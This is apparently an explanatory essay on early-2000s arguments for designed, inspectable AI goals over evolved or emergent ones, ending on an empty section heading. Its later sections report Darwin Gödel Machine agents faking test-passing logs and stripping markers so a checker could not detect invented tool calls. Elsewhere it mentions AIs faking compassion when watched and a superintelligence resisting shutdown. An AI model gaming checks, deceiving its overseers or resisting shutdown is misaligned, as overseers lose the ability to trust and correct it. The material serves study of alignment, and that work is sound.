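# The early-2000s argument for designed and verifiable AI goals over evolved or emergent ones

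## Who made the case, and against which AI projects

Between about 2000 and 2006, a small circle of futurists and programmers argued, mostly by e-mail, about where the goals of a very capable artificial intelligence should come from. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a non-profit he had helped to found, held that the builders must design those goals deliberately, in a form that people can inspect and that stays intact when the AI rewrites its own code. They thought an AI that evolved, or that organised itself out of many interacting parts, might be just as capable, but that nobody could rely on it to be benign. Some of the people trying to build such systems answered that the SIAI plan could not work or put the effort in the wrong place. Most of the argument survives in mailing-list archives and self-published web documents, not in journals.

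### The singularitarians and their institute

"Singularity" in this circle meant the technological creation of greater-than-human intelligence. According to LessWrong's *Singularitarianism*, Mark Plus coined "singularitarian" for its supporters. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) narrowed the term, which had covered anyone who advocated the idea that technological progress would cause a singularity. His definition, which does not mention safety, required a singularitarian to think that creating greater-than-human intelligence was desirable and to work for it. It also excluded anyone who wanted a private singularity, such as a person who hoped to upload first and leave everyone else behind.

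SIAI's founders were in a hurry to build AI. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) named nanotechnology, meaning manufacture to atomic specification, as the technology most likely to wipe out the human race. He argued that a self-improving AI had to arrive before a nanotechnological war, so he set a target date of 2010 and said 2005 would be better. The founders therefore wanted to finish AI research themselves rather than stop it.

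EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists those founders as Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky, and Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives the founding date as 27 July 2000. An early notice on the news site of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology think tank, described SIAI's purpose as designing, developing and teaching the program that would become the first AI beyond human level. SIAI never built such an AI, and in 2013 it took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

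### The mailing lists and the people on them

The oldest of the lists was Extropians, a forum for transhumanists, who wanted to use technology to overcome the ordinary limits of human life. Its members discussed spectacular machines, anarcho-capitalist ethics and policy for the remote future. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) reported a standing complaint that they said too little about what to do now, and he started a separate list for practical projects. Its charter excluded philosophy, ethics and morality, so an argument about the morals of machines had to go elsewhere.

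The SL4 mailing list opened in February 2000. It was named for "Shock Level Four", the highest level on Yudkowsky's scale of how startling future technologies are. A member recalls in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that the big subject there was artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to handle the full range of problems that people can. Members argued over whether AGI would be safe or dangerous by default, and Yudkowsky said it would be dangerous. Another list, called AGI, drew people who were building general AI or wanted to, and some of them also posted on SL4.

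Yudkowsky was 21 when McCullagh (2001), in *Making HAL Your Pal*, profiled him for Wired. He had no academic post, and he wrote nearly all the documents on the SIAI side. The people who argued with him most were these:

- Ben Goertzel, a mathematician by training, was chief technology officer of the AI company Webmind. He was a critic and also an admirer: he supplied a blurb for Yudkowsky's main book-length document, calling it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in years.
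- Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, worked on computer visualisation. He agreed that superintelligent machines would be dangerous and disagreed with SIAI about the remedy.
- Eugene Leitl, a regular on the Extropians list, was chiefly interested in molecular circuitry and had little patience with AI plans that came without a program.
- Richard Loosemore, a cognitive scientist, joined later. He argued that a mind is a complex system whose behaviour nobody can read off from its rules.

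### The vocabulary

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (CFAI; Yudkowsky, 2001) contains the fullest glossary of the debate. It defines a seed AI as an AI built to understand and improve its own design, then use each improvement to make further ones. Such an AI may start out far below human ability. Yudkowsky thought the best existing example was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat whose rules of thumb could modify other rules of thumb, including the ones that did the modifying. These rules were, by Yudkowsky's account, scraps of code that Eurisko spliced and mutated, discarding the ones that crashed, so his best example of a seed AI relied on something close to variation and selection.

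A hard takeoff is the passage from human-level intelligence, or less, to superintelligence within days or hours.

Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI", with a capital F, to mean AI that can make real-world plans and whose actions benefit people and do not harm them. He defined it by outward behaviour, not by any particular mechanism, such as a copy of the human instincts for friendship. He was less careful in his glossary, where he defined an "unFriendly" AI as one that has suffered a catastrophic failure of Friendliness, or one that its makers did not design on Friendly AI principles. Read literally, the second condition makes an AI unFriendly because of how it was built, however well it behaves, which comes close to settling the dispute by definition.

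The distinction between supergoals and subgoals matters more than any of these. A supergoal is a state of the world that a mind treats as desirable in itself. A subgoal is desirable only because the mind predicts that it will lead to something else. For example, a man opens his car door to get in, gets in to drive to work, drives to work to do his job, and does his job for the money. If he loses his keys, opening the car door no longer serves any purpose, so he catches a train. These are all subgoals, and they change with the facts. His supergoal is whatever he ultimately wants the money for, such as his children's welfare, and losing the keys doesn't change it. Yudkowsky thought an AI's goals could be this tidy, though he didn't think people's were, and he called the human goal system a "godawful mess".

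### How people hoped to build a mind

SIAI itself bet on a large, hand-designed architecture. Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to need a tremendous amount of original coding, and he rejected the older hope that a few simple principles would suffice given enough hardware or stored knowledge. He first planned an open-source project with an industry around it, but switched to a private research team within months of founding SIAI.

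Yudkowsky wanted the machinery underneath an AI's concepts to be designed by hand, and he expected the AI to learn much of the rest. He was not proposing a return to classical symbolic AI, in which programmers type in facts as strings of labels. Such a program might include a line for the fact that humans can eat hamburgers, but it would run exactly the same if arbitrary codes replaced the words, because all the meaning was in the programmer's head. Yudkowsky took this criticism from the AI researcher Drew McDermott.

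In evolutionary computation, the programmer writes a test instead of a solution. The computer generates candidate programs, scores each one, copies the best with random changes, and repeats this for many generations. The resulting program passes the test, but the programmer may have no idea how it works. Hugo de Garis was the enthusiast for this method whose name came up on the mailing lists. He evolved neural networks on special-purpose hardware, hoping to grow an artificial brain.

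Other researchers modelled their systems on the brain. In a neural network, the designer chooses the wiring and a learning rule, and training sets the connection strengths, which hold everything the network has learned. Proponents of self-organising systems went further. They expected useful structure that nobody had designed to appear when many semi-independent parts interacted.

Goertzel's Webmind combined designed and emergent elements. His staff wrote modules for reasoning, language and data analysis, and experimented with genetic algorithms, a form of evolutionary computation. Goertzel expected further intelligence to emerge from communities of Webminds interacting on the Internet. The company closed in 2001, and he went on to build a related successor, Novamente. Webmind is a reason to treat "designed" and "grown" as the ends of a scale. People had designed much of it, but from SIAI's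 point of view they had not designed its goals to remain stable.

### An exchange in October 2000

Before SIAI had published any method, Leitl was arguing for a temporary halt to AI work. When Brian Atkins, the director of SIAI, objected that no "Turing Police" existed to enforce a halt, Leitl replied that perhaps there should be. He admitted that the debate had driven him to a position he would once never have dreamed of taking, and he did not expect the danger to become relevant for two or three decades. In the same message, he asked Atkins and Yudkowsky to reconsider whether they would end up with the thing they were trying to build, "especially if you decide to use evolutionary algorithms as part of the seed technology".

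Atkins (2000) replied on 2 October that SIAI should worry Leitl least, since it had "no plans at this point to make use of evolutionary programming techniques". He thought Leitl should worry instead about de Garis, who was only waiting for faster processors. Atkins also quoted a message Goertzel had sent to SL4 the night before. Goertzel wrote that he had no big concerns about an AI turning evil from motives of its own, because AIs on the Internet would not grow up among predators and prey. He worried more about bad people using AI.

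Leitl and Atkins agreed more than their tone suggests, since both thought that someone who evolves a mind may not get the mind they intended. Leitl concluded that everybody should wait, and Atkins that SIAI should proceed by another method, while Goertzel did not see the special danger in evolving one. Atkins's reply offered little reassurance, though, because "at this point" left open the possibility of evolving an AI later, and SIAI could decide against evolving an AI without knowing how to design one.

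### The texts

On 18 April 2001, Yudkowsky (2001) announced a draft of the method for open commentary in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*. He had planned a small supplement to an earlier paper, but it took him eight months and came out more than twice as long as the rest of that paper. Its table of contents includes the heading "Conclusion: Evolution is not safe". Leitl was not persuaded and sided with an anonymous critic whose verdict was "Worthless speculation. Call me when you have running code". Tymes (2001), another list member, agreed with Leitl.

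The finished version, CFAI 1.0, appeared on 15 June 2001. SIAI released its Guidelines on Friendly AI, recommendations for anyone developing AI, the same day. Hibbard's *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) attacked both documents, beginning with their neglect of politics. He sent the critique to SL4 and the AGI list at the same time.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should aim at what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. He later restated the danger for academic readers in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. The draft is dated 31 August 2006, and Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković published the chapter in their 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*.

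### The argument in four steps

Across these writings the case for designed goals comes down to four steps.

1. Intelligence does not bring benign goals. In CFAI Yudkowsky made an action depend on two things, the outcome that a mind desires and its beliefs about how to get there. A mind that wants a wet sponge, and wrongly believes that fire makes sponges wet, will set the sponge alight. Learning better changes what it does with the sponge. It supplies no reason to want a different sponge. Yudkowsky had come to this view late and perhaps not completely. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, which he revised in April 2001, Yudkowsky recalled having once been sure that "superintelligent" meant "super-ethical", and he still marked the idea "probably true".

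2. Evolution and emergence do not supply the goals that a builder intends. Selection keeps whatever scores well, and a self-organising system settles into whatever its parts produce together. The builder's intention enters only through the test or the starting rules. Proposals to let diverse populations of AIs interact and evolve would, Yudkowsky wrote in CFAI, make Friendliness "substantially more difficult", which is a milder claim than the heading about evolution. Goertzel's reply was that the test itself could be benign: an AI on the Internet would succeed by being useful to people.

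3. A self-improving AI may soon be beyond correction. Yudkowsky compared the designer of an AI to the engineer of a toll bridge. The accountant is cautious if he expects half the traffic, but the engineer is cautious if he expects ten times the traffic, most of it heavy lorries. In the same spirit a designer should assume a takeoff lasting weeks or hours, an AI with nanotechnology of its own, and no chance to pull the plug on a faulty first version. Yudkowsky also thought a very fast takeoff the likeliest course of events. Goertzel pictured a slow rise inside a human economy, and Yudkowsky (2000), in a message of 24 October, hoped to change his mind or at least persuade him to overdesign for the fast case. A great deal hangs on this disagreement. If the rise is slow, a builder can evolve an AI, watch it, and repair or scrap it, and the unreliability of evolved goals is then a reason for careful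 testing more than a reason to give up evolution.

4. So the goals must be designed, inspectable and stable from the start. Yudkowsky did not have a complete rulebook in mind. He thought that theorising about the right rules was "worse than useless" without a theory of how an AI could learn what is Friendly and why it would want to learn it. He also took it as nearly certain that the programmers would make mistakes. What they had to get right at the outset was the part of the design that would let the AI accept their corrections later.

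## What goals an evolved mind would have

Yudkowsky analysed evolved AI in CFAI somewhat reluctantly, because he felt no duty to make a method safe if SIAI did not plan to use it. But evolution was popular among academics, and he thought evolutionary projects might get ten times as much money and hardware as their nearest rivals, which could make up for what he considered a poor method.

### The chess tournament

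His main example applies evolutionary computation to an AI that already has general abilities. Randomly altered copies of the AI are scored only on how well they play chess, and the best players are copied for the next round.

Suppose the original AI wants to help people and plays chess only because it predicts that winning will help them, which makes winning a subgoal. A random change in one copy removes the link between winning and helping, so that copy simply wants to win. It plays as well as the others, or slightly better, because it spends no time working out why it should win. Over many generations, its descendants replace the others. Yudkowsky concluded that any set of supergoals would collapse into the simplest and most efficient one, "Win at chess."

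General abilities are lost in the same way, as mental machinery that works for thinking in general gives way to machinery that works only for chess. Random changes involve no foresight, so nobody notices in advance that a change will destroy something useful. The score also doesn't test for the lost feature, so losing it looks like a gain in efficiency.

An evolved mind would also lack context-sensitivity, the ability to drop a subgoal when it stops serving the goal behind it. An AI that plays chess to please its opponent should stop if the opponent has a heart attack. But no opponent has a heart attack during the tournament used to select the AIs, so selection doesn't favor those that would stop.

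Yudkowsky thought that even this crude procedure might produce a superintelligence if it had about 10^25 operations per second. The superintelligence would probably not be Friendly, and he admitted he did not know what it would be instead. He would have used the method only as a last resort, if self-replicating nanomachines were already consuming the Earth.

The argument has a gap, because an AI that wants to win for its own sake makes the same moves during a game as one that wants to win in order to help people. Both get the same score, so the simpler goal's only advantage is that it takes slightly less reasoning. Selection therefore controls what the AI does in the tournament much more tightly than what it wants.

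Wei Dai pointed to a different outcome in a message to SL4 on the last day of 2003, later republished as *My 2003 Post on the Evolutionary Argument for AI Misalignment*. Natural selection gave people desires that helped them pass on their genes, but people then invented birth control, and whole societies now have too few children to replace themselves. Dai mostly blamed ideas that spread too fast for the genes' defences, but also noted how easily technology had bypassed the built-in desires. If humans are a guide, an evolved mind may want an assortment of things that used to go with a high score, rather than what the score measured or what its builder intended. This is a worse problem than the chess example for anyone who hopes to pick a good test, because a mind can pass the test for thousands of generations and stop serving its purpose once it has new options.

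### Survival and reproduction

Yudkowsky argued that an AI evolved in the chess tournament would not fear death or want offspring as animals do, although people who discussed evolved AI often assumed it would. Only losing threatens the AI's code or its running program in the tournament, so the AI would evolve an instinct to protect its pawns, which come under attack, but not its own memory system. A wish to reproduce would add nothing to the AI's play, because winning is the only way to reproduce. An AI that started out wanting offspring would end up wanting only to win.

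Yudkowsky's denial applies to survival as something the AI wants for its own sake. An AI can also want to survive in order to achieve another goal. CFAI predicts that a Friendly AI would keep itself in working order so that it could go on helping people. A superintelligence that cared only about chess, but understood the world beyond the board, could reason the same way and resist anyone who tried to switch it off. So Yudkowsky removed one bad reason for expecting an evolved AI to be hostile, but he did not show that it would be harmless.

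Goertzel (2002) agreed that human selfishness came from natural selection and that an AI could in theory do well without it. In practice, he and his colleagues found that they had to give their prototypes the goal of keeping themselves healthy. An early system had to treat using up all its memory as bad immediately, without first working this out from a concern for other living beings. Goertzel thought a mature system might be able to drop the goal, but his team had deliberately added a drive that, by Yudkowsky's reasoning, the chess tournament would not have produced.

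### Two ways to keep a feature

CFAI describes two ways of improving an AI. The AI can rewrite itself, or someone can evolve it. The conditions under which a feature survives differ between the two.

For a feature to survive when an AI rewrites itself, the AI's model of itself has to include that feature, so that the AI can reject changes that would damage it. The model also has to record what the feature is for by linking it to its parent goal. Otherwise the AI may accept a change that serves the subgoal better but defeats the subgoal's purpose.

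A tournament used to evolve an AI has to specifically reward any feature the AI is meant to have. To preserve context-sensitivity, it also has to include situations that call for different actions. A chess tournament, for example, would need some games that the AI ought to abandon.

Yudkowsky did not believe that any self-contained test could be as varied as the real world, so he held that blind evolution would always erase context-sensitivity eventually. But he thought evolution had to be blind only at the beginning, when the AI is too limited to foresee what a mutation will do. If the first AI already has a detailed idea of Friendliness, and the tournament covers a decent range of situations, any simple mutation of that idea may well fail at least one test. A complicated mutation could pass every test, but he hoped it would take so long to appear that the builders would have stopped using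 blind evolution by then.

Builders could improve the odds by evolving the AI one component at a time, scoring each on its own job and leaving the goal system out of the process. A component that began to interfere with the goal system would then show up as faulty.

### A tournament run by Friendly AIs

Yudkowsky next supposed that he was wrong and that evolving whole AIs was the only route to greater-than-human intelligence. He asked whether Friendly AIs could run the process on themselves. His example starts with an AI that is not yet smarter than people but understands its own design and has a solid grasp of Friendliness. It gets a new computer with a thousand processors and makes a hundred copies of itself, each running on ten processors. The copies compete, and the best twelve become parents.

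Twelve parents can form 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 different pairs. If each parent can also mate with itself, there are 12 more matings, which makes 78. The 78 offspring and the 12 parents make 90 AIs, and mutated copies of the top ten bring the population back to 100 for the next round.

Each of these AIs competes only because it expects the contest to produce more capable Friendly AIs, and it has no reason to continue if the contest puts Friendliness at risk. The AIs therefore inspect the design of each newcomer. Yudkowsky expected most harmful changes to be obvious, with fewer at each higher level of difficulty in detecting them.

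He proposed a light inspection that uses a tenth of the available computing power and ought to catch everything by itself, followed by a full inspection that uses all of it. If the full inspection catches something the light one missed, the AIs treat this as a mock catastrophe and abandon the format as unsafe. He reckoned that a thousand bad changes would get past the light inspection alone before one got past both. A long run in which the full inspection finds nothing the light one missed would therefore be good evidence that no bad change has got past both.

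To do lasting harm, a change would have to pass the inspections, alter the running AI's goals without that AI or its neighbours noticing, and help the AI reproduce. The community could keep copies of the original AI to compare itself with. Yudkowsky thought it close to absurd that such changes would accumulate unnoticed. He pointed out that evolution had occasionally produced a genuine altruist even among humans, who had no Friendly goals to begin with, no access to their own source code, and nobody opposing the evolution that shaped them.

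The thousand-to-one ratio is a guess, and it applies only to defects that more computing power helps to find. If the AIs share a mistaken idea of what Friendliness requires, a defect that fits the mistake will pass both inspections. The example also starts with a Friendly AI that somebody has already designed, so it doesn't help a builder who hopes that evolution will produce Friendliness.

### The verdict in 2001 and in 2004

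The verdict in CFAI is more graded than its heading, which says flatly that evolution is not safe. Yudkowsky judged undirected evolution unsafe and could think of no way to make it acceptably safe. Directed evolution might work, but it would be substantially less safe than self-modification, and extremely unsafe if the builders did not have Friendliness in mind or expected the AI to think like a human. Evolving separate components was an improvement on evolving whole AIs, though still not Friendly. He then described a tournament that "would probably work out okay", run by people who took full responsibility for the outcome. It would have to:

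- start from an AI that can recognise and correct its programmers' mistakes in its own goals
- evolve components and protect the goal system
- use training scenarios that separate Friendly behaviour from unFriendly behaviour
- aim at Friendly AIs, not at copies of human instincts such as reciprocity
- make survival and reproduction depend entirely on performance at set tasks
- screen each new design as early as possible.

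His advice was still not to use evolution at all.

Three years later, Yudkowsky was much harsher. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) listed directed evolution among the ways to wipe out the human species. He objected that directed evolution is probabilistic and keeps no invariant target, meaning a goal that stays the same through every change the system makes to itself. Small risks add up over many changes. If each change has a one-in-a-thousand chance of corrupting the goal, and nothing repairs the damage, the goal has about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand changes.

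The 2004 list does not include a reason why the inspections of 2001 would fail. Yudkowsky had raised his standard and now wanted near certainty that the goal would hold through self-improvement, so he no longer accepted a tournament that would probably work.

### Goertzel's society of Webminds

Goertzel was less confident about how evolving AIs would treat one another than about how they would treat people. The message Atkins forwarded in October 2000 included a long excerpt from Goertzel's forthcoming book, *Creating Internet Intelligence*, which describes how a society of Webminds might go wrong.

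Goertzel proposed making Webminds compassionate by programming each one's happiness to rise when it sensed that those it dealt with were happy. On its own, this rule would produce "a community of morons" contentedly exchanging nonsense. So Webminds would also take satisfaction in discovering patterns and pleasing users, and they would pay each other for intelligent answers. Goertzel's company had not built a large network of Webminds, but he reported that its simulations supported the idea.

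Then somebody adds a selfish Webmind. It accepts help from the compassionate ones but gives none, so it outperforms them and can, in Goertzel's phrase, "make itself king". Other owners notice and release their own selfish Webminds, and the compassionate society dissolves. In biological terms, compassion was not an evolutionarily stable strategy, because a rare newcomer without it gains an advantage.

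Goertzel considered a global authority that would admit only compassionate Webminds, but rejected it because nobody owns the Internet. The remaining option was ostracism. If compassionate Webminds refuse to deal with selfish ones, even when refusing does them some harm, selfishness stops being an advantage. But they first have to recognise which Webminds are selfish. Selfish Webminds would learn what the others were looking for and fake it, and some perfectly compassionate ones would look selfish by accident. Greater intelligence would not solve this problem, because it would improve deception as much as detection.

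He stayed optimistic because he expected Webminds to be adaptable. People are stuck with instincts that suited tribal life, while a Webmind that found itself too violent could rewire itself. This assumes that it would want to change, but a selfish Webmind that benefits from its selfishness has no obvious reason to remove it.

Another of his examples weakens his argument. He wrote that Webminds that look after their young will have more successful offspring, so evolution will give Webminds an instinct for childcare. This instinct is pleasant but has nothing to do with usefulness to people. Once Webminds reproduce by their own choice, selection favours whatever helps them reproduce, and human customers matter only as far as they affect reproduction.

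Members of SL4 later debated whether selection would act on advanced AIs at all. Yudkowsky held that noticeable selection pressure requires many conditions at once: limited resources, frequent deaths to free them up, competing types with heritable traits, large differences in those traits and in reproductive success, a correlation between the two, and many generations. He also thought intelligence could improve a design vastly faster than selection could.

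Perry Metzger, replying in January 2004, thought this list much too demanding. He noted that many single-celled organisms evolve without a fixed lifespan, and that a slight advantage compounds. He accepted that future minds would design their descendants instead of mutating them blindly, but argued that companies also design their strategies and competition still selects among them. If Metzger was right, designing each AI carefully does not remove the problem of the selfish Webmind, because competition can favour selfish designs over compassionate ones.

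In May 2002 Goertzel suggested a more controlled version of benign selection, in which someone evolving artificial creatures could make compassion the criterion of fitness. A person or a simple AI would act as "mating-master", deciding which creatures reproduce and rewarding compassion. "I don't see why not," Goertzel wrote, but he conceded that subtle effects might stop the process from ever producing complex intelligence, and that nobody yet knew whether they would. He preferred to engineer an AI and expected that approach to succeed sooner.

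This is close to one of CFAI's own safeguards, the training scenarios that separate Friendly from unFriendly behaviour. It also has the same problem Goertzel had found with ostracism. A mating-master sees only behaviour, so a creature that acts compassionately when watched will reproduce as well as one that is compassionate.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses variation and selection to improve coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to read, write and run code. The experiment began with one agent that had two tools, for running commands and for editing files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring high scorers with few offspring. The parent analyses records of its own test runs, chooses an improvement and writes it into its code to make a new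 agent. The system tests the new agent on programming problems and archives it if it still runs and can edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the problems on SWE-bench, a set of real faults in software projects, up from 20.0% at the start. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

The procedure was much safer than the chess tournament. A language model wrote the changes, so they were not blind, and the agents could not alter the selection procedure or the language model inside them. The rule that an archived agent must still be able to edit code also follows CFAI's recommendation to test specifically for a feature the builders needed to keep. Because the language model stayed frozen, the experiment cannot show what an evolved mind would want, but it can show whether selection favors agents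 that score well or agents that serve the purpose behind the score.

The results go against Yudkowsky on the loss of general ability. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score, although selection had never involved Polyglot. Agents evolved only on Python problems did somewhat worse in other languages than agents evolved on all the languages, but still far better than the starting agent.

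The agents did game a test, however. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the developers' own account, describes an agent that wrote a fake log showing that software tests had passed. The agent had never run the tests, and it later mistook the log for a real one. This fault came from the underlying language model, not from selection. The model tended to invent tool use when it had to process a very long record.

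Zhang and colleagues tried to evolve agents that did not invent tool use. They scored each agent on three SWE-bench problems, with a maximum of 2 for using real tools throughout and inventing nothing. Genuine tool calls left special markers in the log. If the same markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call, and the agent lost points. Over 150 rounds, one agent reached 1.67 without cheating, partly by deleting invented tool calls from its output. Another reached 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the markers, against explicit instructions, so the checking program could no longer detect the tool use that the model was still inventing. The experimenters had hidden the checking program from the agents, and this kind of cheating was more frequent when they left it visible.

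This supports Yudkowsky's central point about selection. The builders wanted honesty but used markers to measure it, and the top-scoring agent had removed the markers. A mating-master who rewarded signs of compassion would run the same risk. Goertzel could answer that nobody was harmed and that the developers caught the cheating by reading the archive, which records every change. That is a fair answer as long as people are able to read the changes and have time to.

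### Whether untested traits wear away

SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, does not check whether an agent refuses to write harmful programs. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured refusals in an agent that worked on SWE-bench for three rounds and saved a digest of the strategies it had learned. The agent refused 99.4% of harmful requests beforehand and 54.4% when it could use the saved strategies, while the success rate of attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. No mutation took place and the language model did not change, so the erosion happened differently from that in the chess tournament. *SEABench* (2026), a later benchmark for self-evolving agents, criticises the comparison because it does not establish that the evolution steps, rather than chance or some other factor, caused the failures.

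Evolution strategies, a method for training neural networks, come closer to blind mutation. The trainer makes many copies of a model with small random changes to its internal numbers, scores each copy, and shifts the original towards the changes that scored well. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used this method to train a small language model on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and kept testing the model on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a passage. The Countdown score levelled off after about 200 rounds, but the HellaSwag score kept falling, to about 10% below its best. Reinforcement learning on the same puzzle left HellaSwag scores stable.

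Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, found much less damage. They trained four models and confirmed that evolution strategies move a model's internal numbers over 40 times as far as reinforcement learning does, but most of this movement had little effect. They gave the three models trained on school mathematics 32 attempts at every question in five unrelated tests. Evolution strategies raised the chance of at least one right answer on average, while reinforcement learning lowered it. Some scores still fell under evolution strategies. The smallest model's single-attempt score on HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts, dropped from 27.6% to 24.9%.

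Ba and colleagues attributed the earlier result to overfitting, because Abdi and colleagues had trained on only 200 examples and checked one model on one other task. Random mutation also does not seem especially likely to produce gaming of the score. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) reported less of it than under reinforcement learning.

These results are evidence against the idea that whatever the score leaves out is lost quickly or automatically. They are weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's claim that it is lost "eventually", because Ba and colleagues trained for only one or two passes through their data.

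## Whether a powerful mind could be designed rather than evolved

The case for designing an AI's goals assumes that someone can design the mind that will have them, which Leitl doubted. If only evolution can produce a powerful mind, SIAI's alternative of designing one is impossible, and Yudkowsky's warnings about evolved goals are a reason not to build such a mind at all.

### Leitl's two routes

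On 6 September 2000, J. R. Molloy, another member of the Extropians list, suggested that superintelligence might emerge from genetic programming. Leitl agreed about the method but not about the prospects. He saw every reason to presume that humans would not create superintelligence by explicitly programming it. As a joke, he used the error message a computer gives when told to build a file it has no instructions for, with "SI" as the file name. The only two routes he could see to a robust AI were reproducing the brain's biological development in a machine and breeding a program with evolutionary algorithms.

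Leitl cited the software industry as part of his evidence. He wrote on 3 October that programmers had sound methods for writing code with few defects, but that these methods did not scale to high complexity. By May 2001 he had based a forecast on this. Hardware was improving much faster than people's ability to write software for it, so more and more of its capacity would go unused, and AI might then emerge explosively.

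Leitl also pointed out that evolution had already produced people. In a May 2000 message, he called it the only general method of producing programs "which we certifiedly know works". He cited experiments in which evolution had configured rewirable chips. The resulting circuits were tangles of feedback loops, but they were more compact than a human engineer's circuits for the same jobs.

Leitl admitted that this success did not yet extend to complex tasks, partly because a random change to machine code usually crashes the program. He therefore wanted to start by evolving the mutation procedure itself. Small programs would modify one another inside a simulated computer, where crashes do no damage, until one emerged whose changes mostly left the code working. The rest of his plan depended on this "magic mutation function", which nobody had found, so his approach, much like SIAI's, had to be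 taken on trust.

The existence of people shows that evolution can produce intelligence, but it doesn't rule out other methods. Leitl himself described human intelligence as a second general method. He set it aside because the brain comes with no documentation, which makes it hard to reverse-engineer. But engineers routinely design things without knowing how their brains do it.

Others on the list doubted that his preferred method would work. In the 2001 thread, one objector thought evolutionary algorithms were excellent for specialised modules but poor for vague or very complex problems. Hal Finney listed what had to be true before evolved AI could end the world, and the first item was that the process would produce any kind of AI.

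### Why culling would not help

Molloy's plan for safety was to breed AIs in large numbers and terminate the unfriendly ones. Leitl asked how anyone would supervise a billion AIs and guarantee that none would be hostile in any possible situation, and said he had "not a ghost of an idea" how to do it.

He did not expect cooperation to arise by itself either. Agents learn to cooperate when they meet repeatedly, recognise one another and both benefit. A superintelligence would gain nothing measurable from people, just as a villa owner gains nothing from an ant colony three streets away. Molloy had compared early AIs to dogs, which sometimes bite people but almost never kill them. Leitl replied that the right comparison was a world in which a single dog bite kills everybody.

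He also argued that a useful AI has to be unpredictable, because otherwise a simple algorithm could do its work. This argument is weaker than it looks, because an AI's actions can be unpredictable even when its aim is known. For example, we can't predict the moves of a strong chess program, but we know it will try to win. The problem with an evolved AI is that its breeder may not know its aim.

### Restraint

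On 25 September, Leitl (2000) wrote that Yudkowsky was right to distrust evolutionary algorithms, because they were extremely unlikely to produce a friendly result. Earlier that month he had said that he slept soundly as long as Yudkowsky's project stayed away from biology and evolution. This reassurance was also a criticism, because a project that avoided both would never produce anything if only those two routes worked.

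Leitl also doubted that the project could keep evolution out. On 2 October he argued that anything that copies itself imperfectly while resources are limited becomes subject to selection, whether or not diversifying is one of its goals. An AI that spread far enough would have to make remote copies of itself, and those copies would form a population.

Leitl proposed that nobody build AIs with evolutionary algorithms until there were mature "uploads", human minds running on computers. He thought uploads would be less dangerous than AIs because they would start off more slowly. He did not believe that the world could give up a technology permanently, but he thought it might be enough to speed up one and hold back another.

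On 29 September, Leitl set out some rules:

- The authorities would regulate any code that used evolutionary algorithms to mutate machine instructions, and would enforce the rules more strictly as single installations grew more powerful.
- They would outlaw projects that spread such work across volunteers' home computers.
- Laboratories would keep their machines permanently offline in secure buildings. Disks could go in but never come out, and staff would destroy old ones with thermite.

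These rules were meant to contain infectious code, and he did not claim they would contain an AI. They would close some gaps and provide more time. He would use a nuclear weapon "without a second thought" on anybody who was about to succeed in building a superhuman AI too early, in defiance of a universal moratorium.

Four days later he wrote that nobody should regulate the field until something in it came close to being dangerous. He thought the available hardware would determine when that happened. He did not say how much hardware it would take, but he believed the Internet as a whole already had enough.

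Yudkowsky (2000), in *Eugene's nuclear threat*, objected to the coercion. He believed that whatever policy anyone adopted, one group would create one mind, and that mind would create the Singularity. He thought the best available course was to trust the engineers, and he was willing to trust any successful team that showed a basic concern with Friendly AI.

When Leitl asked SIAI to reassess its own project, Yudkowsky answered that his team would have plenty of chances to observe the AI's goals before the final step. They would see whether it twisted their suggestions and how it handled ambiguous cases. They would also wait until it had changed its philosophy or architecture at least once without help and remained Friendly.

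This answer is reasonable as an account of SIAI's own conduct, but it does not address the other teams. Leitl had already pointed out that any thousand responsible scientists would include at least ten lunatics, and that the rest would make mistakes.

### De Garis's evolved modules

At least one builder was openly taking the evolutionary route that worried them both. *"CAM-Brain": ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project* (1996) described de Garis's plan to finish an artificial brain of a billion neurons by 2001. He evolved strings of instructions, such as "extend" or "turn left", for growing a circuit's wiring, and scored each circuit on its performance. He thought a brain was too complex to design but might still be buildable, because evolution can continue as long as scores keep rising, however complicated the circuits become. He conceded that the products "tend to be black boxes".

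Even this project required a lot of design. De Garis wrote about 11,000 rules by hand for a two-dimensional version and expected the three-dimensional one to need 150,000. *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains*, by de Garis, Korkin and Shimohara, describes a later plan in which people would also choose the function of each module of about 1,000 neurons and decide how to connect the modules. The first brain was to have up to 40 million neurons and control a robot kitten.

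In *The Artilect War*, de Garis (2001) wrote that people would have to give up all hope of fully understanding machines that evolved in this way. He was terrified of what they might do, but he carried on because he thought never building them would be a greater tragedy. The billion-neuron brain did not arrive on time, and in 2008 de Garis was starting a four-year project in China to build a brain from 15,000 evolved modules.

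### A budget of a thousand units

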